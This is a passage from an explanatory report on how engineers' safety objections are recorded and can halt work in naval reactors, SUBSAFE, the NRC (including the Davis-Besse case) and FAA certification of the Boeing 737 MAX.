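Rickover's authority came from holding posts in the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission at the same time. When he retired in 1982, a successor with only one of the posts would have controlled only half of the program. Admiral Frank Bowman, then director of Naval Reactors, told Congress in 2003 that President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve what Rickover had built (*2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*).

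The order, reproduced by the Reagan Library (1982), requires one person to head both departments' units. That person may be a civilian but must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, and the President must approve the appointment. The two Secretaries can end the eight-year term early only if both agree. NASA's technical authorities have no comparable protection, since they and the programs they check all answer to one Administrator. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's point that a boss can always take back delegated power still applies to Naval Reactors, but there two bosses must agree to do so.

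A President can normally revoke an executive order by signing another. Congress prevented this in 1984 by passing a law that keeps the Naval Reactors order in force until another law changes it. A 1999 law gave the director a post in the Energy Department's new nuclear security agency, and the text in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406* also preserves the order. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) shows that Congress enacted the protection again on 18 December 2025, in the part of federal law that governs the armed forces.

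### How a disagreement reaches the director

Most technical decisions start as a recommendation from a laboratory or another contractor. The laboratories must write their recommendations without first finding out what headquarters wants to hear. If anyone there disagreed, the recommendation has to include the dissenting opinion and the reasons for not following it.

At headquarters one engineer drafts the reply and circulates it to every section whose field it touches. The director gets a copy on pink paper as soon as the draft is written and can put the reply on hold. Each reviewing engineer has to be satisfied that the action is sound, both in his or her own discipline and overall. If the engineers can't agree, their section heads try. If that fails too, the objectors write a dissent, which goes to the director with the proposal. The director then decides or orders more work.

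Unlike the Thiokol engineers' objection, a dissent at Naval Reactors stays attached to the proposal, and the objector doesn't need to prove that the plant is unsafe to bring it to the director. Each affected section must sign off, and only the director can override a section's refusal.

The safety section is one of about 25. Its head has no hardware to deliver, but the section has no special veto or other power that the rest lack. The office expects all engineers to take responsibility for the safety of their own work and worries that a separate safety department would let the others relax. Bowman said he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions on an important decision, and in such cases managers are supposed to look for objections. Rickover wanted arguments in writing because weaknesses that people miss in conversation "become painfully obvious on the written page".

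Stronger rules apply when a new reactor is tested in the shipyard. A Joint Test Group with members from the shipyard, the ship's crew, the laboratory and the local Naval Reactors office must unanimously approve the procedures and results. The people these organizations assign to watch the plant can stop an operation whenever they see a potentially unsafe condition.

NASA describes all these procedures but no actual dispute, and most of the office's technical requirements are secret. The public record therefore doesn't show how often a dissent has delayed a reactor's start, or how often engineers have kept an objection to themselves.

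### SUBSAFE: three offices that must agree

Naval Reactors' authority ends at the reactor plant. A separate program, SUBSAFE, covers the risk that a submarine floods and cannot resurface. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard.

The exact cause of Thresher's loss is unknown. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A brazed pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, spray shorted the electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. Ice then probably blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints. During her last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them by ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship, and found 14% substandard. At that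 rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard, but the ship still went to sea.

Under SUBSAFE, three offices share the decision to let a submarine sail, an arrangement that slides from a Navy briefing at the National Academies call "separation of powers". Program managers run the work and are responsible for cost and schedule. The technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to accept any departure from them. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office audits the work. Before sea trials, the program manager, with the other two offices' agreement, presents the evidence to a certifying official. Representatives of both offices attend, and any of the three offices can stop the process until a problem is resolved. A second review follows the trials.

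SUBSAFE also requires a signed record of every weld and test. Without that record, the Navy will not certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. The burden of proving that the joints are good therefore stays with the program manager.

The three offices are somewhat less separate than they sound. The head of the Undersea Warfare Directorate certifies submarines after major overhauls. In 2003, the safety office and the technical authority's representative both belonged to that directorate, so a representative who withheld agreement would have been delaying a superior's certification.

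The separate safety office dates only from 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began. Its early audits found discrepancies, and a wider review, made more urgent by the loss of Challenger, concluded that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals. No certified submarine had sunk in that time, so the decline had not shown up in the loss record.

### What the safety record can prove

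By 2003 the Navy had run reactors of 27 designs in 210 ships for more than 5,400 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If accidents happened at random at a rate of one per 1,800 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in 5,400 would be about 5%, so the record is good evidence that the true rate is lower. With 103 reactors, that rate would mean an accident about every 17 years. The true rate could still be one per 5,400 reactor-years, or an accident about every 52 years, since that rate would give a 37% chance of no accidents so far.

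Naval Reactors' safety record also depends on how an accident is defined. Thresher's reactor shut down while the submarine was flooding, and the crew lost propulsion they might have used to drive her upward. That loss was part of the sequence that killed 129 people, but it doesn't count as a reactor accident because the reactor was not damaged first.

SUBSAFE's record is easier to compare with the period before it. Sullivan counted 16 submarines lost outside combat from 1915 to 1963, about one every three years. In the next 40 years the Navy lost one, Scorpion, in 1968. It had never been certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. Rear Admiral Clarke Orzalli, who chaired the program's oversight committee, wrote that no certified submarine was lost in its first 50 years.

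At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so chance does not explain the drop. But the old rate covers everything from the primitive boats of 1915 to the nuclear ones of 1963, and it measures losses per year without adjusting for how many submarines were at sea or how often they dived. Better designs and training would have reduced losses even without SUBSAFE. The program probably accounts for a good part of the drop, since it addressed the faults that investigators suspected in Thresher, but these figures aren't enough to determine how much.

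### Whether others could copy it

NASA compared the Navy's arrangements with the shuttle's and found that Naval Reactors was organized more like the shuttle program than SUBSAFE was.

| | Shuttle program in early 2003 | Naval Reactors | Submarine programs under SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls technical requirements | The program's own managers | The director, through the section heads | The Navy's chief engineer, outside the program |
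| Who tries to settle a dispute first | The program manager, after hearing engineering and safety | The sections concerned, by agreement | The program manager and the technical authority, by agreement |
| Who gets an unsettled dispute | Any of several senior managers | The director | The heads of both sides, then a common superior |

Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia board, told Congress in October 2003 that he wanted a built-in process that would work without senior managers having to step in once cost and schedule pressure returned, according to SpaceNews. SUBSAFE is closer to this than Naval Reactors, where one senior manager settles every serious dispute.

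That concentration of power works better at Naval Reactors than it did in the shuttle program, partly because the office is independent of the people who want the ship. Naval Reactors is responsible for both safety and delivery within the reactor program, but it is independent of the shipbuilder, and the reactor stays shut down if it refuses approval. The director also has engineering experience, serves for eight years, and can expect to still be in the job when today's shortcuts cause trouble.

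Part of Naval Reactors' safety record must come from the reactors themselves, which are designed to fail slowly and leave the crew time to respond, whereas the shuttle could fail within seconds. The Navy also writes requirements it expects to meet and allows few exceptions. NASA wrote some that it knew it could not meet and then waived them, and a technical authority that routinely grants waivers has little power to refuse one.

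Naval Reactors serves a single customer, the Navy, which can't buy its reactors elsewhere. A delay reduces the Navy's time at sea but doesn't lead it to switch to a competitor. An organization with commercial rivals would lose more by being equally cautious, and its director would face pressure that Bowman never did.

Secrecy limits outside checks. The civil nuclear regulator and its advisory committee review new naval reactor designs, but nobody outside the government can. In the early 1990s, congressional auditors spent 14 months at the program's laboratories and land-based reactors with free access to people and records. The auditors read more than 1,700 incident reports, mostly about problems such as blown fuses and loose wires, and reported no significant deficiencies. Later checks include the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors’ Facilities*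 (2016), but all of these checks are occasional.

Internal checks have also missed cheating on exams. In 2010 the captain of the attack submarine Memphis lost his command after crew members shared answers to training exams. In 2014 the Navy found that sailors at its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had been sharing answers to a qualification exam for years, and it expelled at least 34 of them from the nuclear program. The cheating came to light because a sailor reported it; none of the audits or private letters had revealed it. False exam results weaken the director's control over who may run a reactor.

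### Why it has lasted

The legal protection is the easiest feature to copy, but it can't fully explain why the office's authority has lasted, because Rickover kept his for decades before the order existed. He kept it by controlling who entered the program and knowing its technical details. The order preserved part of this by requiring a technically qualified director, and the office preserved the rest by promoting from within. Many of its senior people run a field office and then return to headquarters. New engineers commit to five years, and the best may stay for a career.

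The eight-year term and the need for two Secretaries to agree would also make a bad director hard to remove. So much information and so many decisions go to the director that an incurious or timid one could weaken the dissent procedure without changing any rules. The Navy relies on careful selection to prevent this. That has worked so far, but only a handful of people have held the job since Rickover.

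The 2025 law did not change the structure. Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026), in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*, still list the program under both departments, with Admiral W. J. Houston as director. On the shipbuilding side, the Navy now has a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for submarines, Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Gaucher called a 2028 delivery of the first Columbia-class submarine "absolutely achievable" but difficult. He also described about 780 days of submarine maintenance delays in fiscal 2026 as a significant improvement. If the 2003 procedures still apply, the new submarine will need Houston's personal permission to start its reactor, and the technical authority and the safety office will have to agree before sea trials begin.

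## Civil nuclear power: recorded disagreement and the Davis-Besse reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian power reactors in the United States and can order any of them to shut down. Unlike Naval Reactors, it does not have to deliver a plant of its own. A company can challenge a shutdown order in litigation but cannot overrule it. An NRC engineer who thinks a plant is unsafe has to persuade a manager to order a shutdown. Staff who fail to do so have two formal ways to record their disagreement.

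### Non-concurrence and the differing professional opinion

Non-concurrence applies to documents still in draft. Several reviewers normally have to agree to a document before a manager signs it, and NRC rules allow an employee who helped write or review it to refuse agreement and give reasons in writing. The managers responsible must respond, but they can then sign the document despite the objection, so non-concurrence is a dissent channel even though it resembles a required sign-off.

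A differing professional opinion challenges a position that the agency has already adopted. NRC (2023) describes the steps in a directive. The author normally tries to settle the matter informally, then files a form that explains the disputed position, the alternative and the likely consequences of ignoring it. A program manager screens the filing and may broker a settlement. If that fails, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, usually including one the author nominated. The chair cannot be the author's supervisor, and as far as possible the members should not have worked on the disputed position. The panel agrees on a summary of the issues with the author, investigates and writes a report.

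The head of the office that issued the disputed document normally makes the decision and does not have to follow the panel's conclusions. An employee who loses can appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's senior staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. The 2023 directive set goals of 135 business days for the first decision, including 75 for the panel's report, and 77 for an appeal, or about ten months in total.

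The directive forbids retaliation, including in performance reviews, and instructs panels to disregard the author's motives and qualifications. Authors can file through a manager to keep their names confidential, but a freedom-of-information request might still reveal them. The 2023 revision drew on a 2018 study of reprisals against staff who raised concerns, so earlier promises of protection had apparently not solved the problem.

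The disputed decision normally stands while the panel reviews it, although senior officials can act at once on an immediate danger. This matters most when the decision is temporary. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how the NRC let the owner run the reactor for up to 62 days with only the other generator, and how staff filed differing opinions against the approval. An answer that took 135 business days, or about 27 weeks, would have come long after the 62 days ran out.

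Staff rarely use either route. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports about ten formal cases a year or fewer. Figures on how many changed a decision are much harder to find. Panels do sometimes side with the employee who filed the case. In the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), about an illegal waste shipment from a plant in Washington State, the panel could not understand why the agency had accepted the company's review of how far the problem extended, and it upheld that part of the complaint.

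In 2008 scientists found the Shoreline fault less than a mile offshore from the reactors at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector there, first refused to concur in an inspection report on the subject and in 2013 filed a differing opinion. He argued that the fault could shake the plant harder than the earthquake its license required it to withstand, and that the reactors should not run until the owner had resolved this. The NRC rejected his opinion.

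The panel rejected Peck's case in 2014. It relied on an earlier analysis of how the plant would withstand strong shaking from another fault, the Hosgri, and on the agency's finding that the Shoreline fault would shake the plant no harder than that. Peck had argued that the Hosgri analysis could not replace the one the license required because its methods were less cautious. The dispute was largely about which standard applied, and the agency that had chosen the standard also ruled on his objection. Peck lost his appeal that September, and the reactors kept running throughout the dispute.

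### Davis-Besse: the order that nobody issued

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. Its reactor vessel has a carbon-steel lid about six inches thick, and 69 nozzles that guide the control rods pass through it. In 2000 and 2001, operators of similar plants found cracks in their nozzles. A crack all the way around a nozzle could let it shoot out, leaving a hole through which cooling water would escape. In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked owners of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, which meant shutting down, or to explain why they could safely wait.

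By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 most susceptible plants without an agreed inspection date. FirstEnergy, its operator, wanted to wait until a refueling stop on 30 March 2002. All six other reactors of the same make had cracked nozzles. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, and the agency's lawyers had no legal objection. Samuel Collins, the head of reactor regulation, sent it to his superiors with a memo that called operating past the deadline without an inspection "unacceptable". *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (2002), a report by campaign groups, credits the threat of such an order with making another company, Dominion, shut down two reactors for inspection before the deadline.

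The NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reconstructed what happened next in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). On about 27 November, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor 7 °F cooler until then, and assign an operator to help with emergency cooling.

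On 28 November, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met to consider the offer. They first voted on whether to accept it or issue the order, and three people voted for the order. The manager running the meeting then held a second vote on whether anyone expected a nozzle to fail, or another serious event, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely. Collins asked the three dissenters whether they were comfortable with the result, and they told him they did not feel strongly enough to file a differing opinion. He dropped the order.

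The second question was much easier to agree on. The NRC estimated the chance of a nozzle failure at about 1 in 50 per year, or roughly 1 in 400 for the extra seven weeks, so someone who wanted the order could still honestly call a failure in that period unlikely. The second vote put the NRC's dissenters in a position similar to that of Columbia's engineers, who had to show that something was wrong before they could get photographs.

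Filing a differing opinion would probably not have stopped the plant in time. On the 2023 directive's timeline of 135 business days, the first decision would have come in June 2002. But it would have documented the dissent. The NRC kept no record of who attended the meeting, how they voted or what they discussed, so the public knows about the three dissenters only because the Inspector General interviewed staff afterwards.

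Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. Inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles, only one of which ran around a nozzle. In March, during repairs, workers found a cavity about the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had probably been eating into the steel for years. There, only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the pressurized water, and it was not designed to do that. The plant did not restart until 2004.

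### What the reviews concluded about cost and schedule

The Inspector General concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Staff had chosen the December deadline for practical reasons and struggled to explain to the commissioners' advisers why January would be more dangerous. The Inspector General also found that the agency had informally begun to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, although the law allowed closure when the agency merely lacked reasonable assurance of safety. Collins said he had lacked a regulatory basis for the order, but nobody else the investigators interviewed raised that concern. FirstEnergy's president said a telephone call would have been enough to make him shut the reactor down before the deadline.

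The commissioners rejected most of this in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003). Richard Meserve, the chairman, wrote on their behalf that one of the five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the agency's request had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and that the staff had agreed unanimously that the plant could safely run until February. He added that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted and that nobody had known about the corrosion. Meserve conceded only that the staff should have documented the decision sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's offer.

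Meserve was right that the staff had predicted the cracking well. But the unanimity he cited came from the second vote, and he did not mention the first. Cost could have decided the shutdown date even if everyone in the room thought the plant safe enough, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by Congress's auditors, now the Government Accountability Office, reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's records neither supported nor refuted its denial that cost had driven the decision.

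GAO judged that the NRC's decision process lacked credibility. The NRC had no guidance for shutdown decisions, so it used the guidance for amending licenses. In September 2001, staff had concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of that guidance's five safety principles. The NRC never documented how FirstEnergy's offer changed that conclusion. One official called the offered measures "window dressing". The operator described as "dedicated" also had other duties.

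The risk estimate also exceeded the usual limit in the agency's own guidance. The NRC multiplied the 1 in 50 yearly chance of a nozzle failure by a 1 in 370 chance that the failure would damage the reactor core, which gave an added risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year. This was more than five times the level above which the guidance would normally rule out a license change. NRC officials replied that the extra risk would last only seven weeks and that they had allowed higher risks elsewhere. They also disputed having used this figure, but GAO found no record of another. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion.

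FirstEnergy had planned to run the reactor until 30 March. The staff's objection, through the draft order, moved the shutdown forward by six weeks. The dissenters had not foreseen the cavity, but the inspection they wanted led to its discovery.

### Stop-work rights and complaints inside plants

Federal rules require quality-assurance staff at nuclear plants to be independent enough of cost and schedule to raise safety problems, and plants commonly tell every worker to stop a job that looks unsafe. A worker can halt a repair this way, but stopping a reactor takes an operator's decision, an automatic system or a limit in the license. Davis-Besse's license required the plant to shut down completely within 30 hours if it found any leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, but nobody could inspect the nozzles properly while the reactor was running.

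Many plants also have an employee-concerns program, an office outside line management that takes and investigates safety complaints, confidentially if the worker wishes. The NRC encourages these programs but does not generally require them. They are channels for dissent, and the office cannot keep a reactor shut down. A worker whose complaint is not resolved can go to the NRC, and federal law forbids retaliation.

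In 1992, George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, objected that the company was moving all the hot fuel from the first reactor at its Millstone plant in Connecticut into a storage pool during refueling, sooner than the reactor's license allowed. He got nowhere inside the company for about three years, then petitioned the NRC in August 1995. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. The first reactor had already stopped for refueling, and by the end of that month technical problems had stopped the other two.

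The NRC then required a vote of its commissioners before any of the three reactors could restart. It also ordered the company to hire an outside body to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the remaining one never ran again. Galatis's complaint had brought much closer scrutiny of whether Millstone was following its licenses, and the problems that emerged kept the reactors shut. Although Northeast Utilities could reject his complaint, it had no power to overrule the NRC.

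### Faster dissent and fewer inspections

The NRC's dissent channels have changed since President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the agency, in May 2025. Congress had already called for some of these changes in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which told the NRC to keep the effect of differing opinions on its decisions and schedules in proportion to their safety significance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), which followed a workshop that included former commissioners, recommended faster handling of differing opinions and ways to settle them without escalation.

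In March 2026 the agency cut its time targets sharply, as Nuclear News reported.

| Route | What it disputes | Before March 2026 | Target since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | A draft document | 59 business days, typically | 11 to 15 business days |
| Differing professional opinion | An adopted position | 135 business days, as a goal | 11 to 21 business days |

A new screening tool ranks each case by safety significance, and the agency will not reopen issues it has already addressed. Staff assigned to a case will work only on that case until they finish it. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said that many past cases had not been very significant for safety and that the reviews would be no less thorough. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days.

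Faster reviews could help objectors. If the three dissenters at Davis-Besse had filed under the new targets, they could have had an answer by about the end of December 2001, before the extra weeks of operation began. But a panel that once had 75 business days to investigate will now have at most a few weeks. The two trials did not involve differing opinions. The screening tool also relies on the agency judging how serious an issue is before investigating it, and at Davis-Besse the agency's own risk estimate left out the corrosion.

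The executive order also changed what managers may weigh against an objection. The NRC quotes the order as requiring it to consider the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power, as well as safety, in its licensing and related work. In 2003 the commissioners denied that cost had driven the Davis-Besse decision, but a manager who gives weight to the value of keeping a plant running can now cite the order.

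Staff may also have less to base an objection on. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) announced changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The agency's reason was that operating plants have performed better since 2000. *Continuing Its Reform Push* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that the procedures dropped for resident inspectors had turned up few problems and that the NRC moved their most important checks elsewhere. These are reasonable grounds for cutting inspections, but the NRC had also considered FirstEnergy a good performer while the cavity was growing, and GAO found that this had led to fewer inspections and fewer questions.

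One NRC employee formally refused to concur with a change to how inspectors screen their findings. The staff described the objection in their paper to the commissioners, who approved the new criteria.

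## Aviation: the captain's refusal and the certification of the 737 MAX

US commercial aviation has two kinds of launch, flight departures and the certification of aircraft designs. Nearly 30,000 flights depart each day. In certification, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design before airlines may use it. A captain can keep a flight on the ground if they think it is unsafe, but an engineer who thinks a design is unsafe has much less power to stop its certification, even when the law treats that engineer as the FAA's representative.

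### Two people who can each stop a flight

Federal rules make the captain the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. Scheduled airlines also need a dispatcher, a licensed specialist who monitors the flight from the ground. The rule for domestic flights, the FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), makes the two jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. The dispatcher must cancel or replan the flight if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely. AirlineGeeks' *Airline Dispatchers* (2025) describes the same division of responsibility.

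Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of dangerous flights and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones (both figures are invented). If two such reviewers judged independently and either could stop a flight, they would catch 96% of dangerous flights and wrongly stop 19% of safe ones. The real gain is probably smaller, since the captain and the dispatcher read the same weather reports. The extra false alarms would be hard to accept for a shuttle launch, but an airline can usually tolerate them.

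Roughly one US flight in five arrives at least 15 minutes late, so a captain's refusal attracts little attention, and nobody expects the captain to prove that the plane would have crashed. Captains and dispatchers also hold personal licenses, which the FAA can suspend if they knowingly release an unsafe flight, so a manager who pressures them is asking them to risk their careers. Most pilots at the large US airlines also belong to unions that will contest a punishment.

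The airline can still look for another captain, much as Thiokol found another signer when McDonald refused. But the second captain also risks losing their license. If the first captain wrote a defect in the aircraft's log, mechanics must fix it or formally defer it before anyone flies. Strictly speaking, captains can refuse only to fly the aircraft themselves, but the flight needs some captain's sign-off.

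Captains can face pressure to keep to the schedule during a flight. After Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. An FAA advisory circular repeats that recommendation. The captain of flight 261 had a jammed stabilizer, the movable surface on the tail that controls the plane's pitch, and wanted to divert to Los Angeles. The dispatcher warned him that landing there could mean a long delay. He used his authority to divert anyway, but he didn't know how badly the stabilizer's mechanism had worn, and it failed before he could land.

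### Teaching juniors to challenge the captain

The captain's authority can also silence the rest of the crew. At Tenerife in March 1977, a KLM captain began his takeoff while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear, and the captain answered emphatically that it was. The planes collided, killing 583 people. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. His juniors mentioned the falling fuel but never insisted that he land. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

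After the Portland crash, the NTSB asked for training that would make captains listen and junior crew members speak up. United started a full program in 1981. The FAA made this training, which became known as crew resource management, compulsory for airline pilots in 1998 and for flight attendants and dispatchers in 1999. Captains learn to brief their crews and invite questions. First officers learn to raise a concern in steps, first asking a question, then stating the danger plainly and proposing an action. If the captain still does not respond, the first officer's last step is to take the controls. Hospitals later adapted the method for operating rooms.

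The NTSB's 1994 review covered 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 that involved crew error. In 31 of them, someone had failed to monitor or challenge a mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the 37 accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. If each had been equally likely to be flying, the probability of a result that lopsided would be about 1 in 10,000. Captains probably find it easier to correct a first officer than the reverse. They may also take the more difficult flights themselves, which would explain part of the gap.

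There is less evidence that the training fixed this. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas et al., 2001) reviewed 58 studies and found that trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and behaved differently afterwards, but it could not establish whether the courses had made flying safer. Accidents are too rare for a simple comparison, and airlines were installing better collision and terrain warnings during the same decades. *Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline and found that, even with the training, they stayed silent in about half of the situations that called for speaking up.

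### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

In certification, the manufacturer must show that its design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does, so the burden of proof is formally on the company. But the FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets qualified employees of the manufacturer make many findings on its behalf. Under the current program, called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorizes the company, which selects and manages these employees.

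The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that about 1,500 Boeing employees, then called authorized representatives, acted for the FAA in certification work. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for roughly 60 representatives. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

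When representatives make a finding, the law treats them as independent of Boeing, and formally each one's sign-off is required. But Boeing pays them and decides their promotions. Under the older system, individual representatives dealt directly with a contact at the FAA. The new system put Boeing's managers between them, partly to spare the agency's experts too many inquiries. As a result, the FAA lost much of the information that might have helped it recognize when to doubt a finding.

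### The concerns that stayed inside Boeing

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, the same failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing all 157 aboard.

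The committee found that Boeing's representatives had known about several of the problems years earlier.

| When | What a representative knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to present MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, since a new function might need more certification work and pilot training | The representative agreed |
| 2015 | MCAS might be vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Colleagues largely dismissed the question, and Boeing kept the single sensor |
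| 2015–2018 | A Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, which the pilot rated catastrophic | Several representatives knew, and none told the FAA |
| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly and make the plane hard to control | Boeing found no violation of its requirements and made minor adjustments, and nobody told the FAA |

Federal regulators assumed in their guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds, so the simulator test should have raised doubts about the whole design. But no rule required representatives to pass on such information, and the committee conceded that not every omission had broken the rules.

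The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing also disputed the account of the 2013 meeting, saying the team had agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee answered that the same record limited the name to internal use. Its evidence here consists largely of Boeing's own e-mails and test documents, which weakens the partisan objection.

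It's harder to say what the FAA would have done with the information. According to an international review that the agency commissioned, fully informed FAA engineers would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower the pilots' other controls. But the FAA did not share information well internally either. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the stabilizer and, hours later, got the FAA's agreement to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, although the agency's test pilots learned of it.

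### FAA specialists and their managers

FAA engineers, like those at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can refuse to concur with a document, and their managers can proceed anyway. Several cases at the FAA concerned Boeing.

The dispute over the MAX's rudder cable began with a 1989 crash in which fragments from a broken engine cut a DC-10's hydraulic lines and 112 people died. In 2016 at least six FAA specialists refused to concur with a plan that would let Boeing avoid redesigning the cable to protect it from such fragments. An expert panel agreed with them in January 2017, and so did the oversight board that had convened it. The responsible manager replied that the FAA had followed all its rules and procedures, and the agency certified the plane in March. The committee counted at least 18 FAA officials, including four managers, who had recommended otherwise. It accepted that managers may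 overrule their experts but objected that nobody had persuasively answered the engineering argument.

Boeing decided to remove copper foil that protected part of the 787's wing from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019, but Boeing appealed and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later, on 1 March. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee that manufacturers could build what they liked at their own financial risk. One FAA official believed that Boeing had built the wings early to make refusal expensive. An airline captain rarely faces a comparable situation, because the cost of a refusal does not usually grow before anyone asks the captain to agree.

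Neither the rudder cable nor the missing foil had caused an accident by the time of the report, but engine bursts and fuel-tank fires are so rare that this is weak evidence for either side. The 787's lithium batteries provide better evidence. G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing them in a steel container during certification. FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided the container was unnecessary. The FAA required a vented steel container only after two battery incidents in January 2013 had led it to ground the fleet.

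### Undue pressure and a request to stop the line

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its representatives, and more than 520 answered. Of these, 39%, or about 200 people, said they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. About 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% understood the process for reporting pressure, but that is little evidence of whether they trusted it. About two-thirds of the representatives did not answer, so the true percentages could be higher or lower.

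The FAA's own survey in 2019 and 2020 had a response rate of only 25%. Among those who answered, 69% were comfortable reporting safety concerns, but 49% believed the agency would not address them. In the FAA's certification service, 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. These results suggest that people at Boeing were reluctant to object partly because of what they expected the regulator to do.

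Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, had the confidence to object. On 9 June 2018 he e-mailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 program, that exhausted workers were bypassing procedures and that 38 unfinished planes stood outside the factory. He recommended temporarily stopping the production line. Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but the two did not meet until 18 July. Pierson recalled that when he said the military would stop in such conditions, Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

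Boeing did not stop or slow the line, as Muilenburg later confirmed to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Pierson retired early in August. He wrote to Boeing's board in February 2019, less than three weeks before the second crash, and got no reply. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to either crash, so a halt in 2018 would probably not have prevented them. But a senior manager in the factory could only recommend a pause, and the people above him were trying to increase production from 47 planes a month to 52.

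The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. The plane did not return to service in the United States until the end of 2020. This stoppage after the crashes was far longer than any that Boeing's employees had asked for.

### The 2020 law and what the panel found

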